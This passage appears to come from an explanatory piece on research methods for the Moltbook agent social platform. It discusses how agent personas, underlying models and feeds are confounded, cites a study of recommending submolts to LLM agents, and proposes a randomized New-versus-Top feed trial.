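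The larger problem is that personas, models, instructions and feeds all vary together. In Roytburg and Ippolito's simulations, which rotated personas among models, agents running on gpt-oss-20b commented on one another 44% more often than expected under random mixing. On a real platform, this could look like a preference for similar personas. But agents running on other models also favoured gpt-oss-20b's posts, so much of the apparent clustering came from its general popularity. An observer of Moltbook could not easily correct for this, because only 1.5% of agents name their model in their profile.

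Observers also don't know what each agent saw. In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) used nine weeks of Moltbook activity to predict which new submolts agents would join in the tenth. Recommending the most popular submolts worked better than a standard method that learns each user's tastes, and methods based on which submolts tend to share users worked best. Adding the agents' self-descriptions didn't help. Agents may have weak preferences, or they may rarely have seen anything suited to them. About 63% of posts went to a single submolt called "general", the submolt used in every posting example in Moltbook's instructions.

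Moltbook's operators could resolve much of this by randomly assigning agents to a New or a Top feed for a few weeks and recording every post each agent received. Personas, models and owners' instructions would be about the same in both groups, so a lasting difference in behaviour would come from the feed. The operators could also assign whole submolts, as in the community trial suggested for PolicySim, although agents active in several submolts would make the comparison less clear. Such a trial would be cheaper and less risky than one on people, but would show only how to rank posts for agents.
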